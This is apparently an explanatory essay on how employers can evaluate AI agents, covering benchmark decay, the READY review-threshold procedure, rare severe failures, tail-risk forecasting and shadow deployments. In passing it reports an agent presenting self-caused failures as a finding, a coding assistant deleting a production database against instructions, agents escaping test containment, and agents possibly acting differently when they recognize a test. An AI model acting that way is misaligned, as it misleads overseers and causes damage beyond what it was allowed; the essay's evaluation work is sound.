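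A benchmark score of 65% can overstate how much of an agent's work is usable, because failing some criteria can invalidate the rest. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Anyone who read only the conclusions would have been misled about the models' abilities, however well the agent had met the other criteria.

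The test also makes agents look somewhat worse at Epoch's work than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. If testers drop each task that agents master, the average score covers only tasks that agents haven't yet mastered. Epoch has still responded sensibly by partly automating chart-making while keeping its researchers.

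### Tests that stop measuring

A benchmark can also lose its value with age. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent writes a fix, and automated tests check it. OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, abandoned it in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also audited problems that its models often failed and found that more than half had tests that rejected correct solutions.

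Faulty tests and memorized fixes make each other worse. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even a faulty test, while a model that writes an equally good fix of its own may fail it. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization, and an employer who picked the highest-scoring agent could end up with the worse programmer.

GDPval is also aging because the web changes. More than half its tasks involve live web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are written as if at a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent can now look up what happened. RLI's developers keep 230 of their 240 projects private, which makes it harder for a model to learn the answers in training. An employer has the same protection if it builds a test from its own closed files and doesn't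 publish them.

Even a sound automated test may check less than an employer needs. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of cases, but METR judged none of it ready to merge into the projects. The usual problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code.

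METR followed this in 2026 with a larger study, in which maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed agents' fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes. They also rejected some human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, so some of the rejections reflect disagreement among maintainers. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after comments, as a human contributor normally would.

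FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding-agent company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change by the stricter standard of whether the maintainer would merge it. Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, while GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8%. These agents are much newer than the ones METR studied, so METR's figures shouldn't be used to discount a current score. For an employer, 49% on a test of mergeable work may be more encouraging than 80% on a test that only checks whether the code runs. But each grade covers only one change, and a programmer's role also includes deciding which changes the project needs.

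### Scores for the agent and results for its users

Many agents will work with customers or patients, whose behavior also affects the result. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read descriptions of medical situations, named a condition that might explain the symptoms, and decided what care to seek, if any, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used any source they liked.

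The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people using them on the same situations did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Participants left out important symptoms and often failed to act on a correct suggestion. A second model playing the patient was not an adequate substitute for people, because the simulated conversations went better than the real ones and didn't predict the failures.

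All three models date from 2024. A current one may ask better questions, so the size of the loss would probably be different today. But no test of medical knowledge could have revealed the loss, because such tests don't involve a person who might leave out a symptom or misunderstand the answer. An insurer whose agent will talk to policyholders needs to test it with real policyholders, including some who are upset or don't know which details matter. The insurer shouldn't assume that an agent that scores well on complete claim files will do as well in these conversations.

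### Qualifying an agent together with its reviewers

When employees review an agent's work, the employer needs to know how reliable the agent and reviewers are together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for measuring this, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). The organization sets a reliability target for one kind of work, and the procedure looks for the cheapest way to divide cases between agent and reviewer while meeting that target.

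One benchmark tested 16 agents on 750 cases that involved auditing hospital records. One case asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to establish the patient's usual level of creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), find the time of the scan, check later readings against a clinical definition, and give a verdict with its confidence as a percentage.

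In the first phase, execution, each agent works through the cases alone, and the researchers record its verdicts, its confidence and the evidence it looked up. They then split the cases into two halves of 375. On the first half, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, so an ordinary leaderboard would show them nearly tied.

The second phase is the choice of a review policy. The policy here is a single confidence threshold: the hospital accepts a verdict at or above it and sends everything else to a clinician. The reliability of the combination is then

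reliability = (share accepted × agent's accuracy on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy)

No clinicians took part. The researchers instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right, which let them try every threshold on the saved results and choose the one that needed the least review. They required it to beat the target by five percentage points, because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases usually does so partly by chance.

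In the third phase, qualification, the threshold was fixed and applied to the other 375 cases. An agent qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability, the lowest value still compatible with the results, is at or above the target. For a target of 76%, Sonnet 5 qualified with clinicians reviewing 29.6% of cases, while GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. The difference comes from how well each agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Working backward through the formula gives an accuracy of about 84% for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4 on the verdicts that the hospital would accept without review. Across the 16 agents, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

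GLM-5.2 did not qualify, although its 75.7% accuracy tied for the highest. Its combined reliability on the second half of the cases was 76.2%, just above the target, and a buyer who looked only at that figure would have approved it. But the lower bound was 72.5%, below the target. Even perfect reviewers could not have raised reliability enough, because the model's policy sent them only 10.9% of cases.

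The ten-percentage-point difference between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 should not be treated as a stable measure of Sonnet 5's advantage. Both agents overshot the target: Sonnet 5 with its reviewers reached 85.6% and GPT-5.4 reached 82.8%. Agents tend to state their confidence in round numbers, so only a few thresholds are available, and the nearest one may require more review than necessary. At this target, Qwen-3.7-Plus needed 61.9% review and MiniMax-M3 needed 33.9%, even though they were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4 is better supported than MiniMax's over Qwen, because Sonnet 5 needed less review and was also more reliable.

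A more serious problem is that 76% is a modest target. It is less than four points above what either agent achieved without help. If clinicians get 90% right, a hospital that adopted this target would accept a rise in wrong verdicts from 10% to 24%. The policy for Sonnet 5 beats the target, with about 14% wrong. Compared with clinicians doing every audit, it would save them roughly 70 audits in every 100 but add four or five wrong verdicts, or about 16 audits saved for each extra mistake. That might be a good trade-off for a retrospective audit but a terrible one for a treatment decision.

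The savings shrink quickly as the accuracy target rises. At a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of its cases to review. On the study's assumptions, a hospital that insisted on nearly human accuracy would have gained almost nothing from these agents. Newer models might change that, but the hospital would have to run the test again to find out.

The 90% accuracy assumed for reviewers is also a guess, and the cases that reach them are likely to be the hard ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore calculate how accurate reviewers must be for each agent to qualify. Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers got only 68% of cases right, but GPT-5.6-Luna would need 89%, so one tired clinician could disqualify it. Before relying on its reviewers, a hospital should measure their accuracy by slipping cases with known answers into their queue.

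*Introducing READY*, by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu, states as a principle that a result for one workflow doesn't transfer to another, and invites experts to help build more tests. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and stands to gain if companies decide that they need a separate test for every kind of work. The principle is still sound, and the company has published the testbed so that others can use it on their own cases.

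READY also specifies when a change requires retesting. If the hospital changes only its target or the assumed quality of its reviewers, it can recalculate from the saved results. If the vendor changes the model, or the hospital changes the agent's tools, the agent has to run the cases again. If a hospital's contract included this rule and required the vendor to announce updates, the hospital would no longer have to take the vendor's word that an update was minor.

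The audit study ran each case once, so it can't show whether an agent would give the same verdict again, and it assumes that agents work as carefully on real cases as on ones they may recognize as a test. It also counted every wrong verdict equally. READY allows an organization to add a separate limit on severe losses, but 375 cases are far too few to check a limit like the insurer's 8 severe failures per million. An agent with 100 times that failure rate would still have about a three-in-four chance of completing all 375 cases without a severe failure.

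## Rare and severe errors

An average score mostly measures how an agent handles ordinary cases, because nearly all cases are ordinary. Suppose two claims agents each settle 9,900 of 10,000 test claims correctly. The first makes 100 overpayments of $200, while the second makes 99 of these and also pays $1 million to a fraudster. Both score 99%, but the second agent's mistakes cost about fifty times as much.

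To learn about rare, severe errors, an insurer has to count severe failures separately. A test it can afford will usually find none, so it needs to know how much it can infer from a count of zero.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes n test claims without a severe failure. If its true severe failure rate is p, and the claims are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

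(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests, not that the tested agent has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

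If the agent fails during the test, the tester finds the value of p at which that many failures or fewer would have a 5% chance. In a large test, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two, 9.2 for four and 15.7 for nine.

| Independent test cases | Severe failures | Observed rate | 95% upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 250 | 4 | 1.6% | 3.6% |
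| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.01% |
| 375,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.0008% |

The last row uses the limit from the $1 million example, 8 severe failures per million claims, which requires 375,000 claims without a severe failure (3 divided by 0.000008). An office that handles 50,000 claims a year would need seven and a half years to see that many, and a single severe failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 590,000.

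Requiring zero severe failures also rejects most agents that should pass. An agent that fails severely 4 times per million cases, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 375,000 cases without a severe failure. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a rate of about 0.14 per million, roughly a sixtieth of the limit. The insurer can be fairer by allowing some failures in a longer test. If it allowed nine, the agent at half the limit would pass nearly three-quarters of the time, but the test would require almost two million cases.

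Reviewers also have to recognize severe failures. If they overlook half of them, a clean record of 375,000 cases supports an upper bound no lower than 16 per million. The fraudulent payment in the opening example might look like an ordinary settled claim for years.

### The limits of testing

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

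Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Frequent faults get fixed early, and each remaining one takes longer to find. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated that its makers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that the last would take 340,000 years to appear.

Their figures are less discouraging for office work. A flight-control program may receive ten inputs a second, so even a tiny chance of failure per input adds up over a flight. By their calculation, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough for a system that received only one input a day, if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They set such slow systems aside because their subject was real-time control, but a claims agent is one. An insurer can also shorten the testing by running hundreds of copies on stored claims at once.

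The obstacles are then the expense of the test and the supply of past claims. In the earlier example, each case costs $1 to run and $3 to check, so 375,000 cases would cost $1.5 million. An office with 50,000 claims a year would need nearly four years to recover that, even if the agent saved as much as it could. The office would also have to use claims from the past seven and a half years, many of them made under policies it no longer sells. A vendor could spread the cost over many customers, but only if they all used the configuration it tested.

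Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The United States has 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. A developer could therefore show this fairly quickly and still know almost nothing about whether its cars kill more people.

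Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an observer knows only that a system has run for some period without failing, it has an even chance of running for the same period again before its first failure. After 50,000 claims without a severe failure, the insurer should therefore expect an even chance of one in the next 50,000. After 375,000, the chance of one in the next 50,000 is still about 12%.

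### Adding what is known beforehand

An insurer usually knows more about an agent than its test record. The vendor may have sold similar agents for years, or the agent may have passed other tests. Bayesian statistics combines such prior knowledge with the test record, but the conclusion can easily depend entirely on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude from a thousand-hour test that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer practically has to believe it before the test begins.

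Conservative Bayesian methods reduce this danger by having the assessor state only the part of the prior they can defend, then assuming the worst about the rest. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) starts from a degree of confidence that the software has no faults.

That starting point is too optimistic for a language model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times. A behavior that looks absent may only be rare, so for an agent it makes more sense to start from confidence that the severe failure rate is very low.

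Suppose the insurer is 90% sure that the agent's failure rate is no higher than 1 per million. The calculation then assigns the remaining 10% to the worst case, a rate high enough to do harm but low enough that the test could have found no failures. After n clean cases, the expected failure rate is at most about 1 per million plus 0.04/n. About 5,600 clean cases lower this limit to 8 per million. If the insurer is only 50% sure at the start, it needs about 40,000.

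Both numbers are far below 375,000, partly because the rule of three gives a bound that the agent's rate is unlikely to exceed, while this calculation gives the expected rate, which is used to compare expected costs. But most of the reduction comes from the 90% figure, and the insurer needs a basis for that figure.

A vendor's past success is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of its n previous uses, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes out of three therefore support 80% confidence, and reaching 90% takes eight out of eight. Here a success would be an earlier agent shown to have a severe failure rate of at most 1 per million, and showing that for each agent would take 3 million cases without a severe failure. All eight agents would also have to resemble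 the new one.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive expert analyses meant to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable are also often wrong. Conservative methods are still worth using because they require the insurer to state its prior confidence as a number, and a skeptical colleague can then ask for the evidence behind it.

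### When one fault reaches every case

These calculations assume that cases are independent, but with an agent they often aren't. Suppose the insurer introduces a new flood clause and the agent misreads it. Months later, a storm brings in the first 3,000 claims under that clause, and every copy of the agent makes the same mistake, so all of them are paid. A clean record of 375,000 claims from dry years would not have revealed the error, because it included no flood claims.

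Twenty handlers would probably do better. If each independently has a 1% chance of misreading the clause, there is an 18% chance that at least one gets it wrong, but less than a 1-in-20,000 chance that four or more do. If twenty copies of an agent have the same 1% chance, either all of them misread it or none do. The expected number of wrong payments is the same in both offices, but only the office with agents has a 1% chance of misreading the clause on every claim from the storm. A handler who misreads the clause will also pay claims that her colleagues refuse, and someone may ask why, whereas identical copies would all make the same decision.

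The assumption that people err independently is also doubtful. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program, each written by a different programmer, on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the programmers never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others and a program is more likely to fail on an input where another has failed. Handlers who learned from the same manual will also share some mistakes, though they still differ more than copies of one model do. The insurer can't measure that difference without counting how often two of its handlers make the same error.

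Shared faults also weaken the popular safeguard of having one agent check another. If each misses 1% of fraudulent claims and they err independently, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. But Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, report experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would underestimate how many claims get past both. In the worst case, the checker catches nothing the first agent missed, and the rate stays at 1 in 100. A checker built on a different model should help more, but by an unknown amount.

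Testing two agents together for a while won't show how independent their failures are. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. They might instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, and a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure.

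Ordinary errors are common enough to count, so an insurer can use them to get some idea of how much errors cluster. If errors are independent and rare, the variance of the weekly count should be about equal to its mean, so an agent that averages 9 errors a week should usually make between 6 and 12. If the count swings between 1 and 30, the errors have common causes. As a rough correction, the tester can divide the number of cases by the ratio of variance to mean. With a ratio of 4, 1,000 cases without a severe failure count as about 250 independent cases, and the upper confidence bound on the severe failure rate rises from 0.3% to 1.2%. Severe failures may be more clustered than ordinary ones, so even the corrected bound may be too low.

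### Consistency on the same case

Because an agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, researchers also measure pass^k, the chance that it succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt at every task has a pass^2 of 81%, a pass^4 of 66%, and a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 90%.

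Developers often instead report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For the erratic agent, pass@8 is almost 100%. That figure is useful to a programmer who can try eight solutions and keep the one that works, but not to a customer, who gets only one decision.

A higher pass^k doesn't always mean a safer agent. With the erratic agent, the insurer can run each claim three times and take the majority decision, which raises accuracy from 90% to 97% if the runs are independent. It can also send a person any claim on which the runs disagree. Repetition doesn't help with an agent that fails the same tenth of claims every time. Every copy of that agent will get those claims wrong until the insurer finds out what they have in common.

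*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability. The other three are robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is how well the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows. Rabanser and colleagues split the four dimensions into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench simulates customer service in which the agent makes refunds and changes bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. They ran every task five times.

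Over the two years spanned by these models' releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because more capable models have more ways to approach a task. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, so a buyer should use the study's method to test current agents.

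Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare, severe errors. Their safety score is one minus the product of the rate of rule violations and their average severity. An agent that did the worst kind of harm in 1% of its tasks would score 0.99, and averaging that score with the other dimensions would make a dangerous agent look better. They report safety separately and treat any deterioration as a hard constraint. The most recent models broke far fewer rules than earlier ones, and the most common violation was making incorrect charges or refunds.

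Their score still gives severe errors too little weight for an insurer. A violation of the highest severity counts only four times as much as one of the lowest, whereas the $1 million failure in the earlier example costs 5,000 times as much as an ordinary $200 error. The sample is also tiny. Even if an agent had no severe failures on the 26 airline tasks, the upper confidence bound on its severe failure rate would be about 11%, because five runs of the same task aren't five independent cases.

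### Recognizing what it doesn't know

An agent that recognizes a case beyond its knowledge can hand it to a person before any harm occurs. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) tests for this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and business. A model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions it didn't get right, which measures how often the model guesses when it should admit that it doesn't know.

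The rate varies widely among leading models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for the model before it. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October revision, reports 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The September figure isn't strictly comparable because the revision dropped questions that had become too easy, but that change seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

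A model that answers more questions correctly doesn't necessarily guess less often on the rest. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test with 79% of answers correct. Its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That means it guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, guessed on only 8% of the questions it couldn't answer.

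If two agents had equal knowledge, the one that guessed less would be the better candidate for a claims desk. The scores alone aren't enough to choose between agents, because the test measures recall of facts and a claims agent can look up the policy. An insurer could make its own test by removing a necessary document from some sample claims and counting how often the agent asks for it.

### Learning about the tail sooner

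Testers can learn about severe failures faster by choosing cases where they are likely. Suppose an agent can fail severely only when a customer has just changed bank accounts, which happens in 1 claim in 1,000. A limit of 8 severe failures per million claims then becomes a limit of 0.8% for these claims. To show that the agent meets it, testers need 375 of these claims without a severe failure, rather than 375,000 ordinary ones. This relies on the assumption that the agent does not fail severely on the other 99.9% of claims, which the test does not check.

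Passing a stress test is weaker evidence of reliability for software than for a physical structure. An engineer who loads a bridge with twice its normal traffic also learns how it handles normal traffic, because strain rises steadily with weight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no such scale because it fails on particular, unobvious combinations of events. They therefore regard stress testing mainly as a way to find faults to fix. An agent might handle a huge fraudulent claim correctly and then fail on a small one with two dates in different formats. The agent may also recognize an extreme case as a test, and could then behave differently than it would in normal work.

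Fault injection tests an agent by causing failures in the systems it relies on. Rabanser and colleagues made tool calls, logins and connections fail with a probability of 20%, far more often than a working office would tolerate, and measured how much accuracy fell. With this method, testers can see in an afternoon how an agent behaves when the payment system stops responding halfway through a transfer. They can't see the effect of a fault nobody thought to inject, and because the injected faults are deliberately frequent, they still have to estimate how often such faults happen in real use.

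Testers can also learn more from cases that went well by running each one hundreds of times. A single run shows only whether the case went well that time, while repeated runs may show that it goes badly once in 200. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. They estimate the probability of the unwanted behavior for each test query, take the ten highest probabilities, and fit a line that shows how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

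Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. With ten times as many queries, the negative base-ten logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, it will be 2.7 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.8 for the riskiest of 100,000. The riskiest of the 100,000 would then produce the behavior about once in 60 attempts, although the tester may never have seen it happen.

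Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, with queries about how to make dangerous substances and with system prompts that might lead a model to seek power. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for an extrapolation, but if the true rate is 80 per million instead of 8, severe failures cost the insurer $80 a case instead of $8.

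The method has been checked only on deployments up to a thousand times as large as the test. It relies on ten data points, so an unlucky sample can distort the line. It also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A new kind of fraud would break that assumption, and fraudsters have a reason to invent one. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

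Running each case thousands of times takes a lot of computation, but Angell and colleagues found a way to reduce the number of runs. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, collect some, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. Angell and colleagues also tested it on single answers from fairly small models, and the correction would be much harder for an agent that takes fifty steps with tools.

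*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes changing the agent rather than the forecasting method. It describes fine-tuning a model so that its performance on a few tasks accurately predicts its worst performance on many. Only a developer can do this, and a predictable agent may still perform badly. But an insurer can plan for a failure rate it can forecast, or reject the agent based on that forecast.

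### Limiting the damage

An insurer can also make severe failures cheaper, so that it needs less evidence. If the payment system blocks any payment above $10,000, a wrong payment can no longer cost $1 million. The insurer can then tolerate a rate of 800 per million for the worst remaining failure, up from 8 per million. The number of clean cases it needs falls from 375,000 to 3,750, which it could collect in a month.

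The payment system has to enforce the limit, because an agent might not follow an instruction. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted computer account. The rules then become permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive. Pan and colleagues also note that agents in security tests have broken out of environments meant to contain them, so someone should test the restrictions as well as the agent.

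A limit on single payments doesn't limit the total. The agent that misread the flood clause could pay $10,000 on each of 3,000 claims and lose $30 million in a week. It could also pay $9,000 twice on the same claim. So the insurer also needs limits per claim and per day, with a person deciding whether to raise them. A daily limit will sometimes delay honest claims, most often after a storm, when customers most need the money.

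Some harms don't pass through the payment system. A customer whose claim is wrongly refused may lose her house, even though the refusal initially costs the insurer nothing. Permissions also can't stop the agent from leaving something out, such as a question about the driver whose neck still hurts. To limit these harms, the insurer has to restrict which cases the agent handles, for example by having a person review every proposed refusal and every claim that mentions an injury. The insurer then loses part of the saving that made the agent attractive.

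## Shadow deployments

A shadow deployment tests an agent on live cases without letting its decisions take effect. Medical researchers usually call it a silent trial. It is safer than letting the agent act, and its cases are more realistic than those in a benchmark. But it can't show what would have happened if anyone had acted on the agent's decisions.

### How a shadow run works

At an insurer, each new claim goes to a handler and to the agent at the same time. The agent reads the file, looks up the policy and decides whether to pay, but the software only records its decision. The insurer later compares the two decisions on each claim. Where they differ, another person judges which was right without knowing which came from the agent.

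Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, used a shadow deployment to test a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model made predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024, and that clinicians could not see the predictions. The design also suits agents, although they are much more complex than a predictor. The test covered every admission to three services, so nobody could leave out the awkward cases. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives this realistic mix of cases as a main reason for silent testing, since older training data may lack it.

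The agent has to decide at the same time as the handler, because a week later the file may contain her notes or a corrected estimate from the garage. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more autonomy, tells teams to store each prediction when the workflow makes it rather than reconstruct it from logs. It also advises recording who made each later correction, because some corrections are poor evidence of the right answer.

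The person handling the case must not see the agent's decision either. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an agent that drafted reports for analysts investigating possible attacks on computer systems. Researchers compared its drafts with the analysts' final reports on 108 tickets, using a reuse score that measured overlapping text. The median score was 99.6% when analysts had used the draft's text verbatim, so those reports can't show what the analysts would have written alone. Overlapping text is also a poor measure of agreement, since the median was still 51.3% when analysts had not used the draft's text.

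A shadow run can expose some faults almost immediately. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automatic checker that looks for signs of fabricated text in an agent's output. On its first live run, it raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that legitimately repeats across about ten sources. The alarm would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed the rule within hours, and the checker then ran for 26 days without an alarm. That record is still compatible with false alarms on up to 11% of days, and it can't show that the checker would catch a real fabrication. The evidence for that is a small offline test, in which the checker passed all six defense cases.

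A hospital should decide beforehand what to do if someone reading the logs sees that the agent has caught a doctor's dangerous mistake. Staying silent to protect the experiment would be indefensible. If the hospital has already recorded the doctor's original decision, it can warn her and still use the case in the comparison.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

The simplest result of a shadow run is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the agent and the person reach the same decision. An agent with a 93% agreement rate may not be 93% accurate, because the person is sometimes wrong, and the agent may be right when the two disagree.

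For a yes-or-no decision, let h be the handler's error rate and a the agent's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then

agreement = (1 − h)(1 − a) + ha

If the handler's error rate h is 5% and the agent's error rate a is 2%, they agree on 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 93.2%, of decisions. A perfect agent would agree with her on only 95%, because it would disagree with all her mistakes. An agent that copied her decisions, mistakes included, would reach 100%, so an insurer that chose by agreement rate would prefer it to the perfect agent.

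Errors often aren't independent. The table shows 10,000 claims with the same two error rates in two cases. In the first, the errors are independent. In the second, 150 of the agent's 200 errors are on claims that the handler also got wrong, which could happen if both relied on the same misleading manual.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,310 | 9,450 |
| Only the handler wrong | 490 | 350 |
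| Only the agent wrong | 190 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 150 |
| Agreement rate | 93.2% | 96.0% |

When the handler and the agent make the same errors, their agreement rate rises, although neither has become more accurate. The 150 claims that both got wrong don't show up as disagreements, so nobody looks at them.

A reliable judge of the disagreements can still measure the difference between the two error rates. In both columns, the claims that only the handler got wrong outnumber those that only the agent got wrong by 300, so the agent's error rate is three percentage points lower, however much the errors overlap. But the judge can't tell whether the rates are 5% and 2% or 15% and 12%. To find out, the insurer also has to check a random sample of the claims on which the two agreed. A sample of 300 would contain about five shared errors in the second column and probably none in the first.

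### Judging the disagreements

Reviewers who know whether a decision came from a person or a model may favor one or the other. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a design that avoids this bias. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient encounters. For each encounter, they saw one list of diagnoses and orders without knowing whether it came from one of two models or from the clinician who had treated the patient. They marked every item they disagreed with and added anything missing. Reviewing one list at a time takes more work than choosing between two, but it can expose mistakes that the model and the clinician share.

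Each reviewer received $1,000, or $12.50 per encounter. At that price, an insurer could have all 68 disagreements from a run of 1,000 claims judged for $850. With the independent errors in the table, the judge would find about 49 claims that only the handler got wrong and 19 that only the agent got wrong. That would be enough to conclude that the agent makes fewer errors, by about 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points (95% range). The run would still be far too short for the insurer to learn much about severe failures.

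Judges also make mistakes. If they got 10% of the disagreements wrong at random, the count would be 46 to 22, and the agent's advantage would look a fifth smaller than it is. Judges may also recognize the agent by its prose style. The insurer can reduce this problem by putting both decisions into the same short format, with the amount, the policy clause and one sentence of reasons.

People also need to make the human decisions without help from language models. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated answers from three models and one answer that researchers had prepared by hand, under a rule against using language models. An insurer needs a similar rule, or at least a record of which handlers use chatbots. A handler who consults one may agree with the agent because both got the same wrong answer from similar models.

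### What counts as the right answer

Some studies use a written standard instead of a judge. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a language model with doctors on 493 past hospital admissions. Both chose antibiotics before laboratory results identified the infection. The model's choices followed a predetermined set of prescribing rules more closely than the doctors' did. The study warns against treating this as evidence of patient safety or better care, because it measured no patient outcomes. A doctor may also have broken a rule for a good reason that the records don't mention.

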